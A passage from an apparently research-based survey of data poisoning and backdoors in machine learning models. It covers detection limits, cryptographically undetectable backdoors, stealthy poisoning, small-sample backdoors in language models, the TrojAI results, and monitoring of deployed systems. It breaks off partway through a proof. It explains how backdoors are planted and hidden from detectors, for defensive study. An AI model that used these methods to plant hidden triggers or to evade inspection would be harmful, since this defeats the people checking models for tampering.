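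Certified detection therefore needs an outside assumption, such as a long stretch of data that the attacker did not alter. Shinohara and colleagues instead assume that live readings are clean once the controller starts running. Their controller starts with only the protected files and adds small random variations to its inputs. It uses the new readings to learn how the unprotected sensors depend on the inputs and the protected sensors. It then calculates what the old, unprotected readings should have been. Any difference between these values and the stored ones is the attack.

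This recovers the original data exactly, except for a short stretch at the start, but only if the machine is linear and its whole internal state can be worked out from the protected sensors. The model also assumes that the readings contain no noise. With noisy sensors, an attacker could presumably hide changes smaller than the noise.

### Triggers and natural features

A poisoned set of photographs can be identical to a clean one. Suppose a photo agency specialises in horses and prints its logo in the corner of each picture. A model trained on these pictures may learn to label anything with the logo as a horse. An attacker could create the same training set by adding the logo to some correctly labelled horse pictures, and no one could tell from the images alone who had added it.

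In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without information about the structure of the training data. Defenders typically treat poisoned records as outliers and try to remove them with robust statistics. Khaddaj and colleagues show that such defences depend on assumptions, often unstated, about how a backdoor differs from natural features.

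Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning roughly that no natural feature affects the trained model as much. Under this assumption, they can prove that their detector works. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, point out that the guaranteed version has to solve an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. It is too slow to use in practice, but a faster approximation without the guarantee can detect poison.

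An attacker who knows about the assumption can try a weaker trigger, though the attack will probably succeed less often. Clean data can also violate the assumption. For example, if the agency's logo is the strongest feature, the detector will flag clean pictures of horses.

Flagging images with a logo that a model could use as a shortcut for recognizing horses may be right even if no attacker put the logo there, because anyone who notices the shortcut can exploit it. A defender who wants to remove all such shortcuts doesn't need to know which ones are malicious, but does need to know which features are shortcuts. A mane is also a strong sign of a horse, and a model should learn to use it. Pixels and labels alone don't establish that the mane belongs to the concept "horse" and the logo doesn't.

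### Whether effective poison must leave a trace

The defender can make the same argument as for single inputs. Poison has to change the trained model, so an attack can't succeed often unless the total variation distance (TV) between poisoned and clean datasets is large. Suppose training on poisoned data produces a model with the attacker's backdoor 95% of the time, and training on clean data produces one 1% of the time. The TV is then at least 0.94, even if the attacker altered only one record in 1,000, because TV here compares whole datasets.

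The detector behind this figure trains a model on the suspect data and tests that model with the trigger, so the defender has to know the trigger. A defender who doesn't may be no better off than someone without the attacker's secret list in the earlier example with a trillion possible records.

The figure of 1% is also an assumption about honest data. If honest horse pictures carry the agency's logo, training on clean data produces the "backdoor" every time, and the argument no longer distinguishes clean datasets from poisoned ones. So a successful attack must leave a trace for someone who knows how honest data behave, but Khaddaj and colleagues are right that it need not leave one for someone without that knowledge.

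*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that poisoning shifts the distribution so that individual clean and poisoned records have disjoint supports. If so, TV is 1 and an error-free detector exists. The paper adds that this holds as long as poisons do not occur naturally in clean data, but that condition is almost the same as disjoint supports. It is plausible for an odd coloured patch in a fixed position, but it fails for the logo, the directory, and a wrong label that an honest annotator might have given.

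Even when the condition holds, the defender still has to find the perfect detector. In Garov and Chaudhuri's example of a narrow gap in the clean data, described earlier, nobody can learn that detector from clean records. Pan and colleagues write that no detection method can reliably remove all poisoned samples, and they aim instead to remove enough that the backdoor stops working.

### Detectors that use the trained model

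Many detectors train a model on the suspect data and look at how it represents each record internally. Spectral signatures, a well-known method from 2018, uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these representations vary most. If the poisoned records share a trigger that the model has learned, their representations may lie far out in one of these directions. The defender removes a fixed number of the most extreme records, so they need an estimate of how many are poisoned.

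Pan and colleagues compared this method and six others with their own in 56 combinations of attack, poisoned share and training method. The earlier detectors worked well against some attacks and badly against others, and they worked poorly when the poisoned share was very low (0.05%) or very high (20%). All of them failed against a clean-label backdoor attack that changed a few images too slightly to see. Clean and poisoned records often overlapped in the model's internal representation, so no threshold separated them well.

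Poisoned and clean data overlapped more when the defender fine-tuned an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In self-supervised learning, where the model first learns from unlabelled data, every earlier detector had an average detection rate below 26%. The separation between poisoned and clean data in the model's internal representation therefore seems to depend on the attack and the training method, so a defender can't rely on it.

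One of the seven detectors, confusion training, adds clean images with random labels to the training data, which prevents the model from learning natural features, such as what cats and dogs look like. The model can still learn a trigger, so the records it continues to classify consistently are suspicious. Pan and colleagues found that this method fails when the trigger is closely entangled with the natural features of its class, because the random labels then disrupt both.

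The ASSET detector needs a small set of clean, unlabeled images, and its developers used 1,000. It trains a network to lower a measure of its output on these trusted images and raise the same measure on the suspect data. Clean records in the suspect data resemble the trusted images, so the two effects roughly cancel out for them. Training only raises the measure for poisoned records, so they end up with high values.

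If poison is rare, the clean majority dominates the upward push. A second procedure therefore picks out the most suspicious records first, and only these receive the push. The method assumes that at most half of the data are poisoned. It was the only one of the eight methods that caught the subtle clean-label attack, and Pan and colleagues report reliable results in all 56 settings. These results show that the attacks they tried left a detectable trace, but not that every backdoor leaves one that can be detected using 1,000 clean images.

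### A theorem about effective attacks

Esfandiari and colleagues set out to prove that effective poisoning is always detectable. Their test uses two models, one trained on known clean data and the other on the suspect data. Each model lists the plausible labels for a given picture. A label is included if more than a fraction ε of the reference records fit their own labels at least as badly as the picture fits that label. For an ordinary picture from the same source, the list contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. The test flags a picture when the two lists have no label in common.

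In an example from the paper, an attacker wants a classifier to mistake military jets for airliners whenever the picture contains a small magenta square. For a picture of a jet with the square, the clean model might list only "military jet" and the other model only "airliner", so the test flags the picture.

In the theorem, an attack is effective on a picture if the clean model's list leaves out the attacker's label and the poisoned model's list contains only that label. The lists then have no label in common, so the test always detects the attack. If both datasets were clean and independent, the lists would have no label in common with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is about 10% for ε = 0.05. The proof does not depend on how the attacker designed the poison or how much computing power they had.

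Much of this follows from the definition of an effective attack, which requires the two models to clearly disagree about the altered picture. The test checks for that same disagreement. To run it, the defender needs clean data for the first model and a picture that triggers the attack. If the attack uses a patch, the poisoned training images can serve as such pictures.

In their experiments, Esfandiari and colleagues had a clean version of the whole training set. They added a patch to different shares of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and in a set of traffic signs. They then ran the test on 500 new images with the patch and 500 without. These are the results for ε = 0.05.

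| Images | Share poisoned | Attack success | Patched images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
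| Traffic signs | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test missed fewer patched images as the attack became more successful, which fits the idea that effective poison leaves a trace. The false alarms would be a serious problem for a service that checks every request, but they matter less for someone preparing a training set. Discarding 1.6% of the clean images usually does little harm, unless they all come from a rare group that the model needs to learn about.

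Esfandiari and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen photo. They poisoned 1.1% of the images and trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. The attack succeeded in 35% of the trials. The test had a miss rate of 9% and a false positive rate of 3%, but they ran it on the photos the attacker had targeted. The target of such an attack need not be in the training data, so a real defender wouldn't know which photo to test.

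The proof by Esfandiari and colleagues shows that poisoned items can't be exchangeable with clean data, so swapping the two kinds would change the distribution of the whole dataset. They acknowledge in their conclusion that each poisoned item, taken separately, could still have the same distribution as a clean one. They suggest that an attacker might use only ordinary items and change their order or frequency. They also don't know how much clean data a defender needs.

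### Ordinary records in unusual combinations

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack of this sort on image generators. The attacker keeps the frequency of each feature the same but changes how often two features occur together. Suppose half of the faces in a training set are smiling, half wear glasses, and the two features are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the faces. The attacker raises the shares of smiling faces with glasses and unsmiling faces without glasses to 35% each, and lowers the other two to 15% each. Half of the faces still smile and half still wear glasses, but the correlation between the two features rises from 0 to 0.4.

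Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, using collections of face and food pictures. The generated images reproduced the false association, but their quality was comparable and each of the two features still appeared about as often as before. Someone inspecting the images one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

A detector that knows how often each pair of features occurs together in clean data could detect the change. Mohus and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice because the number of combinations grows quickly and the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled. That seems too pessimistic for pairs of known features. A thousand features form about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can easily count. If a combination normally appears in 25% of a set of 200,000 images, a change of one percentage point is about ten standard deviations, which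 would stand out even among 500,000 comparisons. Triples would be harder because there are about 166 million to check.

The defender still has to know the correct frequencies. Without knowing how often clean photographs show smiling people with glasses, the defender can't tell whether a correlation of 0.4 is natural or the result of poisoning.

### Poison within the model's own errors

When defenders have no clean distribution to compare with, they often fit a model to the suspect data and discard the records that fit badly. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on models that predict a number, using four datasets on loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and could put more weight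 on causing damage or on staying close to the clean data.

Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences made the model's predictions worse than they were with no defence. Even against attacks designed only to do damage, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data were poisoned. With enough poisoned data, the fitted model shifts towards the poisoned records, and the clean records have larger errors. A defence that discards the records with the largest errors will therefore remove clean data and keep poisoned data.

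A defence called TRIM keeps the records with the smallest errors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested it on an artificial example and gave it the exact number of poisoned records. It still began to miss some of them once they made up about 24% of the data.

Their own defence, BayesClean, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects records that fall too far outside the expected range. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases this uncertainty, which widens the range, so BayesClean rejects fewer clean records. It needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the poisoned share. It did better than most other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, but not when poison was rare. A method that used a small trusted set also did well, except on house prices.

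Few attackers can control a quarter of a training set. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that sensors often come from the same few suppliers and share weaknesses, so an attacker who can take over one can take over many with little extra effort.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on a better-equipped defender. The attack targeted world models, which predict the result of each possible action so that a robot or a simulated body can plan its movements. The defender had a model trained on a million clean observations and was fine-tuning it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could alter the recorded outcome in at most 10% of the new observations.

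The attacker kept the alterations close to the normal size of the clean model's prediction errors, which makes them hard to detect by comparing each recorded outcome with that model's prediction. In a task where a simulated dog has to run, the average score fell from 637 to 478, but the data's average deviation from the clean model's predictions rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%.

Hu and colleagues also tried a detector that adds up the prediction errors over a sequence of observations. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the detector had an AUC of 0.864 against a poorly concealed attack. It caught 40% of the poisoned sequences with a false positive rate of 6%. Against the stealthy attack, its AUC was 0.509, barely better than guessing.

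The stealthy attack was less harmful on this task, lowering the average score from 1,784 to 1,641. It also clearly changed the fine-tuned model, whose predictions deviated from reality by 17% instead of 8%. So the poison was easier to notice after training, when it might already have done harm. Hu and colleagues do not rule out that a stronger detector could have found it in the data. For example, a more accurate clean model should make the poison harder to hide.

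### A fixed number of documents in a growing dataset

Backdoors in language models need a far smaller share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested. The number needed also stayed nearly constant when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

This is consistent with the conjecture of Wang and colleagues, where the number of poisoned records that a defence can tolerate grows with the dataset, because N/n is a limit on the best possible defence and ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisoned records. A rare trigger also has little honest data to compete with. An attacker who wants to change a telephone number that appears in 100 honest entries has to outweigh those entries, but has nothing to outweigh when no honest document contains the trigger.

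A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows. In the earlier bell-curve example, with 250 malicious records among a million, noticing the contamination required a distance d of about 1.7 between clean and malicious scores, and picking out most of the malicious records required about 4.1. With 250 among 100 million, these values rise to 2.7 and 5.1, while the attacker does the same amount of work.

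### What the defender has to know

Trusted clean data help only if there are enough of them to detect the difference in question. With 1,000 clean records, as in the ASSET experiments, a defender can estimate the frequency of a common feature to within about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the change in the coin example. Rare features are difficult too. Suppose a small square appears in 0.1% of the suspect pictures and in none of the 1,000 clean ones. A natural feature with the same frequency would be missing from 1,000 clean pictures 37% of the time, so the square's absence is weak evidence of poisoning. With 10,000 clean pictures, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 20,000.

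The defender also has to know that the trusted data are clean. Pan and colleagues suggest manual inspection or automatic screening, but a person can't see the changes in a well-made clean-label attack, and an automatic screen is itself a detector that can fail. Data that the defender collected before the attacker had access would be safer.

Poisoned data is much easier to detect for someone who knows the trigger. They can search 100 million documents for that phrase, and the false positive rate is the share of clean documents that contain it. Defenders rarely know the trigger before training, because the attacker has no reason to reveal it.

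Knowledge of the subject can sometimes take the place of clean data. A person who knows that the corner of a photograph has nothing to do with horses can crop out a logo there without deciding whether anyone planted it. This works only for features the person thinks of. An attacker who spreads a faint pattern over the horse itself leaves nothing obvious to crop.

Records of where training data came from can help identify poisoned data that looks clean. Esfandiari and colleagues describe an attack on Wikipedia, which periodically publishes a copy of its articles that many developers use for training. An attacker edits an article just before the copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo the change. The copied text may look like any other article, but the page's history shows that the edit was made just before the copy and reversed soon after. A developer who used only text that had survived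 for several weeks would avoid most such edits.

Digital signatures can confirm that nobody has altered a dataset since its supplier released it. They offer no protection if the supplier's own data were already poisoned, or if the attacker is an employee or has stolen an employee's credentials.

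## Whether a planted backdoor can be found in the finished model

A defender who missed the poisoned data, or never had access to it, can still inspect the trained model. Companies that download a model from a public repository or buy one from a supplier usually can't see the training data, but they receive the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can examine them for as long as they like.

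Here, the overlap is between two distributions of models. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order, so an honest trainer who repeated the process would get a different model each time. Call the distribution of these models P, and the distribution of models from a malicious trainer Q. As before, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV(P, Q).

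If an attacker only poisons the data and the victim trains as usual, the model can't contain more evidence of the attack than the dataset did, though the evidence may be easier to find in the model. A malicious trainer has more ways to plant a backdoor and may not need any poisoned data.

### A trainer with a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

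"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no test that runs in feasible time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. What the paper proves depends on how much of the model the tester sees.

A trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check with a public key. The altered model gives the attacker's answer when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the tester would have to forge one to see any difference. Even someone who has seen many backdoored inputs can't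 make a new one.

A tester who can read the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by the usual gradient methods. This protects the backdoor, but a buyer who tried to train the model further would probably find the lack of change suspicious.

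The proofs cover only two kinds of network when the tester sees all the weights and the training data. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and the trainer adjusts only the output layer. One kind, called random Fourier features, has hidden units that compute cosines, and the other has ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the hidden weights from a distribution with a faint pattern along a secret direction.

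For the cosine network, detecting this pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern cryptography relies on these problems being infeasible. For the ReLU network, the assumption is that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard, which here means detecting that data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates.

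The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This wouldn't rule out the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply those numbers, or that several parties could generate them jointly. But this works only if the bank already knows which algorithm to run, and many customers pay a firm for that expertise.

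The backdoors that survive inspection of the weights are weaker in another way, because anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. For the cosine network, the key gives its holder no real advantage, because people without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than it provides, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

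### Computational and statistical undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, and they state that "indistinguishability" in their paper always has this meaning. NIST's taxonomy describes the backdoors as "information-theoretically undetectable", which is a stronger claim. It would mean that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is close to zero, so no test would work however much computing power it used.

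If the cosine network has enough hidden units, its weights contain enough information to identify the secret direction. A tester with unlimited time could try every direction and check whether the weights show the pattern. TV is therefore close to 1, and the backdoor stays hidden only because the search takes too long, as with the pseudo-random generator in the first section.

This affects how long a backdoor stays hidden. If someone found a fast algorithm for the lattice problems, defenders could use it to check models they had bought years earlier. No faster algorithm would help them detect a backdoor for which the total variation distance is small.

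### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would not reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors of this stronger kind exist for one class of deep networks. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The first layer must multiply the n input values by a matrix of weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, producing m outputs, where m is much smaller than n. Training must leave this matrix unchanged. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they roughly preserve the distances between points.

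The backdoor is a list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1. Adding z to any input gives a different input with almost the same output. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where a small change to the input changes the output a lot. The backdoor doesn't let the attacker choose the output, but it could still cause harm. For example, a system that finds copies of a picture by comparing network outputs would treat the two inputs as the same picture.

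The trainer picks z first and then draws the first layer at random, subject to the condition that it maps z almost to zero. One might expect this condition to leave a trace. But there are 2^n possible lists, and an honest random matrix maps some of them almost to zero by chance. Let N(A) be the number of such lists for a matrix A. A matrix with twice as many suitable lists is twice as likely to come out of the malicious procedure, relative to the honest one. Writing E for the average over honest matrices, this gives

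TV = ½ × E|N(A)/E[N] − 1|

If every matrix had the same number of suitable lists, TV would be exactly zero. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n, and that TV is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The later layers can't increase TV, because the trainer produces them the same way in both cases.

Honestly trained networks therefore contain such lists too, but nobody knows them. Even a defender who found one could not conclude that someone had planted it. The malicious trainer's advantage is knowing the list, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

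Other people can't find such inputs efficiently if the lattice problems are hard. The later layers preserve distances, so two inputs with almost the same final output must already have had almost the same output after the first layer. Their difference is then a list of small whole numbers that the matrix maps almost to zero, and finding such a list is infeasible under this cryptographic assumption. The backdoor is undetectable even without the assumption, which is needed only to keep other people from using it.

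Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the closest pair of outputs that anyone else can efficiently produce with the distance the attacker achieves. The ratio is at least about

2^(n/m) / √(nm)

divided by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs and m = 100, the formula gives about 10^27 before that division. Depth can use this up quickly. Under a common setting of the leaky ReLU, a unit that shrinks negative values to a hundredth of their size, each layer can cost a factor of 100. After 13 layers, the guaranteed ratio would be down to about 10.

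A small total variation distance (TV) still allows a detector a slight advantage. One simple test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. The backdoor lowers the expected sum from mn to about mn − m, but the sum has a standard deviation of √(2mn). For n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100, the shift is 0.07 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 1%, this test would catch about 1.2% of backdoored models, and the theorem implies that no test can do much better.

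Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, using a network whose first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output recognised about 89% of the pictures correctly. A backdoored picture of an ankle boot ended up much closer to the original than a picture of another boot did. But at this size, the formula for the backdoor's strength gives about 0.02, so the formula guarantees the attacker no advantage. The sum of squares also already shifts by 0.4 standard deviations.

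In separate tests on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, the backdoor was roughly a billion times stronger than anything three other methods found. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable, but think it plausible that no efficient test can detect them.

The class of networks is also unusual. Most people who train networks adjust the first layer, and an ordinary classifier with ten possible answers has to compress its data again near the end, which violates the distance condition.

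### Sparse secrets in standard image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to common image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker changes the weights in the last few layers of a trained model. The changes combine a signal along a secret direction, which involves few coordinates, with random noise that masks the signal.

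Proving that a backdoor is undetectable requires a clean reference that the backdoored model can't be distinguished from. Nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights for such models, so Choudhary and colleagues construct a reference by adding only the noise to the original model. Under certain conditions, this noisy model gives every input the same label as the original, so it is also clean. They prove that distinguishing the noisy model from the backdoored one is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

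They argue that this defeats any sound detector, since a sound detector must pass every clean model. Most defenders don't need a standard that strict. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that flags every model containing this noise, and such a detector could have a low false positive rate in practice because honest suppliers don't normally add the noise to their models.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three types of network and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger had an average advantage of 0.12, so they were right about 56% of the time when half of the models were backdoored. These detectors were not designed for this attack, so a better one may exist.

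The attack also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. For a model that is 90% accurate, even a 1.5-point drop is about five standard errors on 10,000 test images, so a buyer who knew the original's accuracy could notice it. The drop is hard to reconcile with the theorem at these network sizes. If the noise caused it, the reference model doesn't behave exactly like the original. If the secret signal caused it, measuring accuracy distinguishes the backdoored model from the reference. The theorem guarantees only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

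*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical method for planting undetectable backdoors in language models. It relies on program obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes code unreadable while preserving what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is far from practical and that, in this construction, even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated code.

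### Attackers who can only add data

All these constructions require control over the training process or the weights. A supplier, a dishonest employee, or anyone who uploads a model to a public repository has that control. Someone who only plants documents on websites can't use these constructions, because they can't choose the model's random starting weights or edit the trained ones.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this weaker attacker can't get the same protection from cryptography. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs activate the backdoor. The attacker labels some examples according to the rule, and the victim trains on them. If the resulting model follows the rule on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and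 obtain a copy of the rule. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that had the same form but different kinds of key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Both stayed at chance when recovering the key was a hard cryptographic problem.

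The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack. The no-free-lunch theorem of Pichler and colleagues still applies to defenders without such examples. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret, rather than just the labels.

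Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because spectral methods can find the traces they leave. Experiments by Pan and colleagues make this less certain, since spectral signatures and other detectors missed many attacks. Poisoning lacks the cryptographic guarantee of undetectability, but a poisoned model may still pass every test available to a defender.

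### What detectors achieve on ordinary backdoors

The largest organised effort to find backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA wanted software that could quickly and reliably detect backdoors, which it calls Trojans, before anyone deployed the model. Research teams developed detectors on specially made collections of models and competed in a series of rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, presents the results.

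Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models, with reference models for comparison. In large networks, the backdoor's effect on the weights was too faint to stand out. The other main approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

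Detectors that worked on one kind of model often failed on another, and teams needed considerable work to move from images to text. Such failures would be expected if a detector learns how clean and backdoored models differ in one collection. A buyer whose model comes from outside that collection may not have suitable reference models, and the attacker may use a kind of backdoor that the detector's developers didn't consider. The NIST taxonomy notes that trigger reconstruction and model inspection generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, but attackers have also used everyday objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, and triggers that change with the input.

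Reese and colleagues also found "natural Trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut in the same way as the photo agency's logo in the previous section. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove that the trainer was malicious.

Reese and colleagues regard detection as unsolved for large language models. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Trigger inversion can still help with simpler cases. For one family of rules, Kaneko found that examples labelled by an existing inversion method were enough to reconstruct rules of up to moderate complexity, though more complex rules needed more examples.

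Defenders who find a backdoor still have to remove it. The methods tried in TrojAI reduced the threat, but defenders couldn't be sure that a repaired model was clean. Choudhary and colleagues want more research on neutralising backdoors without finding them, which *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies.

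## Monitoring a deployed system over time

The detectors described so far check a single input, dataset or model once. Monitoring means watching a deployed system's inputs, users and results over time. NIST and several researchers recommend it where single checks are unreliable.

Some malicious inputs are identical to honest ones, like the question about dangerous combinations of medicines. The argument for monitoring is that the whole history can reveal an attack that no single input gives away. This assumes that an attack usually involves more than one input. Attackers may need many attempts, open several accounts, or cause damage that somebody reports. The argument also assumes that the defender can record and connect these events and, though this often goes unstated, will notice the attack early enough to prevent most of the harm.

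Several inputs from one source can be far easier to classify than a single input, as the bell-curve example showed, but how much the extra inputs help depends on what the attacker does.

### Why a fixed model is easy to exploit

Some attacks consist entirely of clean inputs. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes an attacker who sends ordinary test images to a classifier until it gets one wrong, and then sends that image again and again. If the classifier's error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r images on average to find a mistake. If they can send m images in total, the error rate under attack is about

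(m − 1/r) / m

A classifier with an error rate of 2% makes its first mistake after about 50 images. An attacker who can send 10,000 images can find that mistake and then resend the same image, which raises the error rate on those 10,000 images to about 99.5%.

Every image in this attack comes from the clean distribution, so a detector that examines images one at a time cannot detect the attack. But honest users almost never send the same photograph 9,950 times, so the total variation distance between honest and malicious sequences is close to 1.

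A more accurate classifier doesn't solve the problem. To keep the error rate under attack at 5% over 10,000 images, the classifier could make only about one mistake per 10,000 ordinary images, and Goodfellow thinks many tasks are too ambiguous for that. Adding randomness to the answers doesn't help much, because the attacker can look for an image that the classifier gets wrong more than half the time. Letting the classifier decline to answer when in doubt makes mistakes rarer, but an attacker can still succeed by finding a single one.

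Goodfellow concludes that a model has to keep changing while it is in use. His simplest example is a classifier that memorises every input and refuses to classify the same one twice, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an input that it misclassified. He presents it only as a toy, since an attacker could add a little noise to each copy. An attacker with their own copy of the model could also collect thousands of different misclassified inputs in advance and use each one once. The defence would inconvenience honest users too, for example when two people who received the same newsletter both ask whether it is spam.

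The attack is also harder if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer. With ten classes and an error rate of 2%, perhaps one image in 500 produces that answer.

Failed attempts are riskier for some attackers than for others. An attacker can upload fake news photographs from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector misses, with almost no risk, but someone who tries to fool a face-recognition camera at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time.

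### Making attacks easier to notice

Defenders can also design a classifier so that the attacks it misses are easy to notice. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that very strict classifiers make successful attacks hard to notice, because the only attacks that get past them look just like legitimate data.

They illustrate this with inputs that have N yes-or-no features. The honest training example is all "yes" and the malicious one is all "no". A lenient classifier requires just one particular feature to be "yes", so a random guess passes half the time. A strict classifier requires all N features to be "yes". With N = 10, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing the strict classifier, but an input that passes is identical to the honest example, so the defender can't notice the attack or retrain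 the classifier to exclude it. An attacker who gets past the lenient classifier has a 1 in 512 chance of matching the honest example.

In an experiment on artificial data with ten features, a strict classifier let through 4% of attacks and a lenient one let through 99%. Of the attacks that got past the strict classifier, 67% fell inside the region of honest data, compared with 10% for the lenient one. On data about the mouse movements of people and bots, the strict classifier let through 88% of attacks, so the overlap came with much less protection.

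Sethi and colleagues suggest training the deployed classifier on only half of the useful features and keeping the rest for detection and recovery. An attacker who probes the classifier can't learn that the hidden features matter. They tested this against an attacker who imitates clean data as closely as possible.

| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with half | Attacks that pass the deployed model | Attacks that pass a model using the hidden features |
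|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

The hidden features don't stop the first attacks, but they reveal between a third and two thirds of them afterwards. The method also assumes that the attacker has no genuine data to study. But anyone can collect genuine web pages and work out which features distinguish them from phishing pages, without querying the classifier. Once the defender starts using the hidden features to block inputs, attackers can probe for those features too.

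### The theorem behind NIST's advice

NIST bases its recommendation on Vassilev's adaptation of Gödel's theorem, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The argument involves a policy, which divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a checker, which receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to the theorem, for every checker there is a true statement that it can't verify, whatever proof it receives.

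Vassilev proves it as follows:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless words to one produces another.
2. Choose a number n, and for each unacceptable prompt x consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
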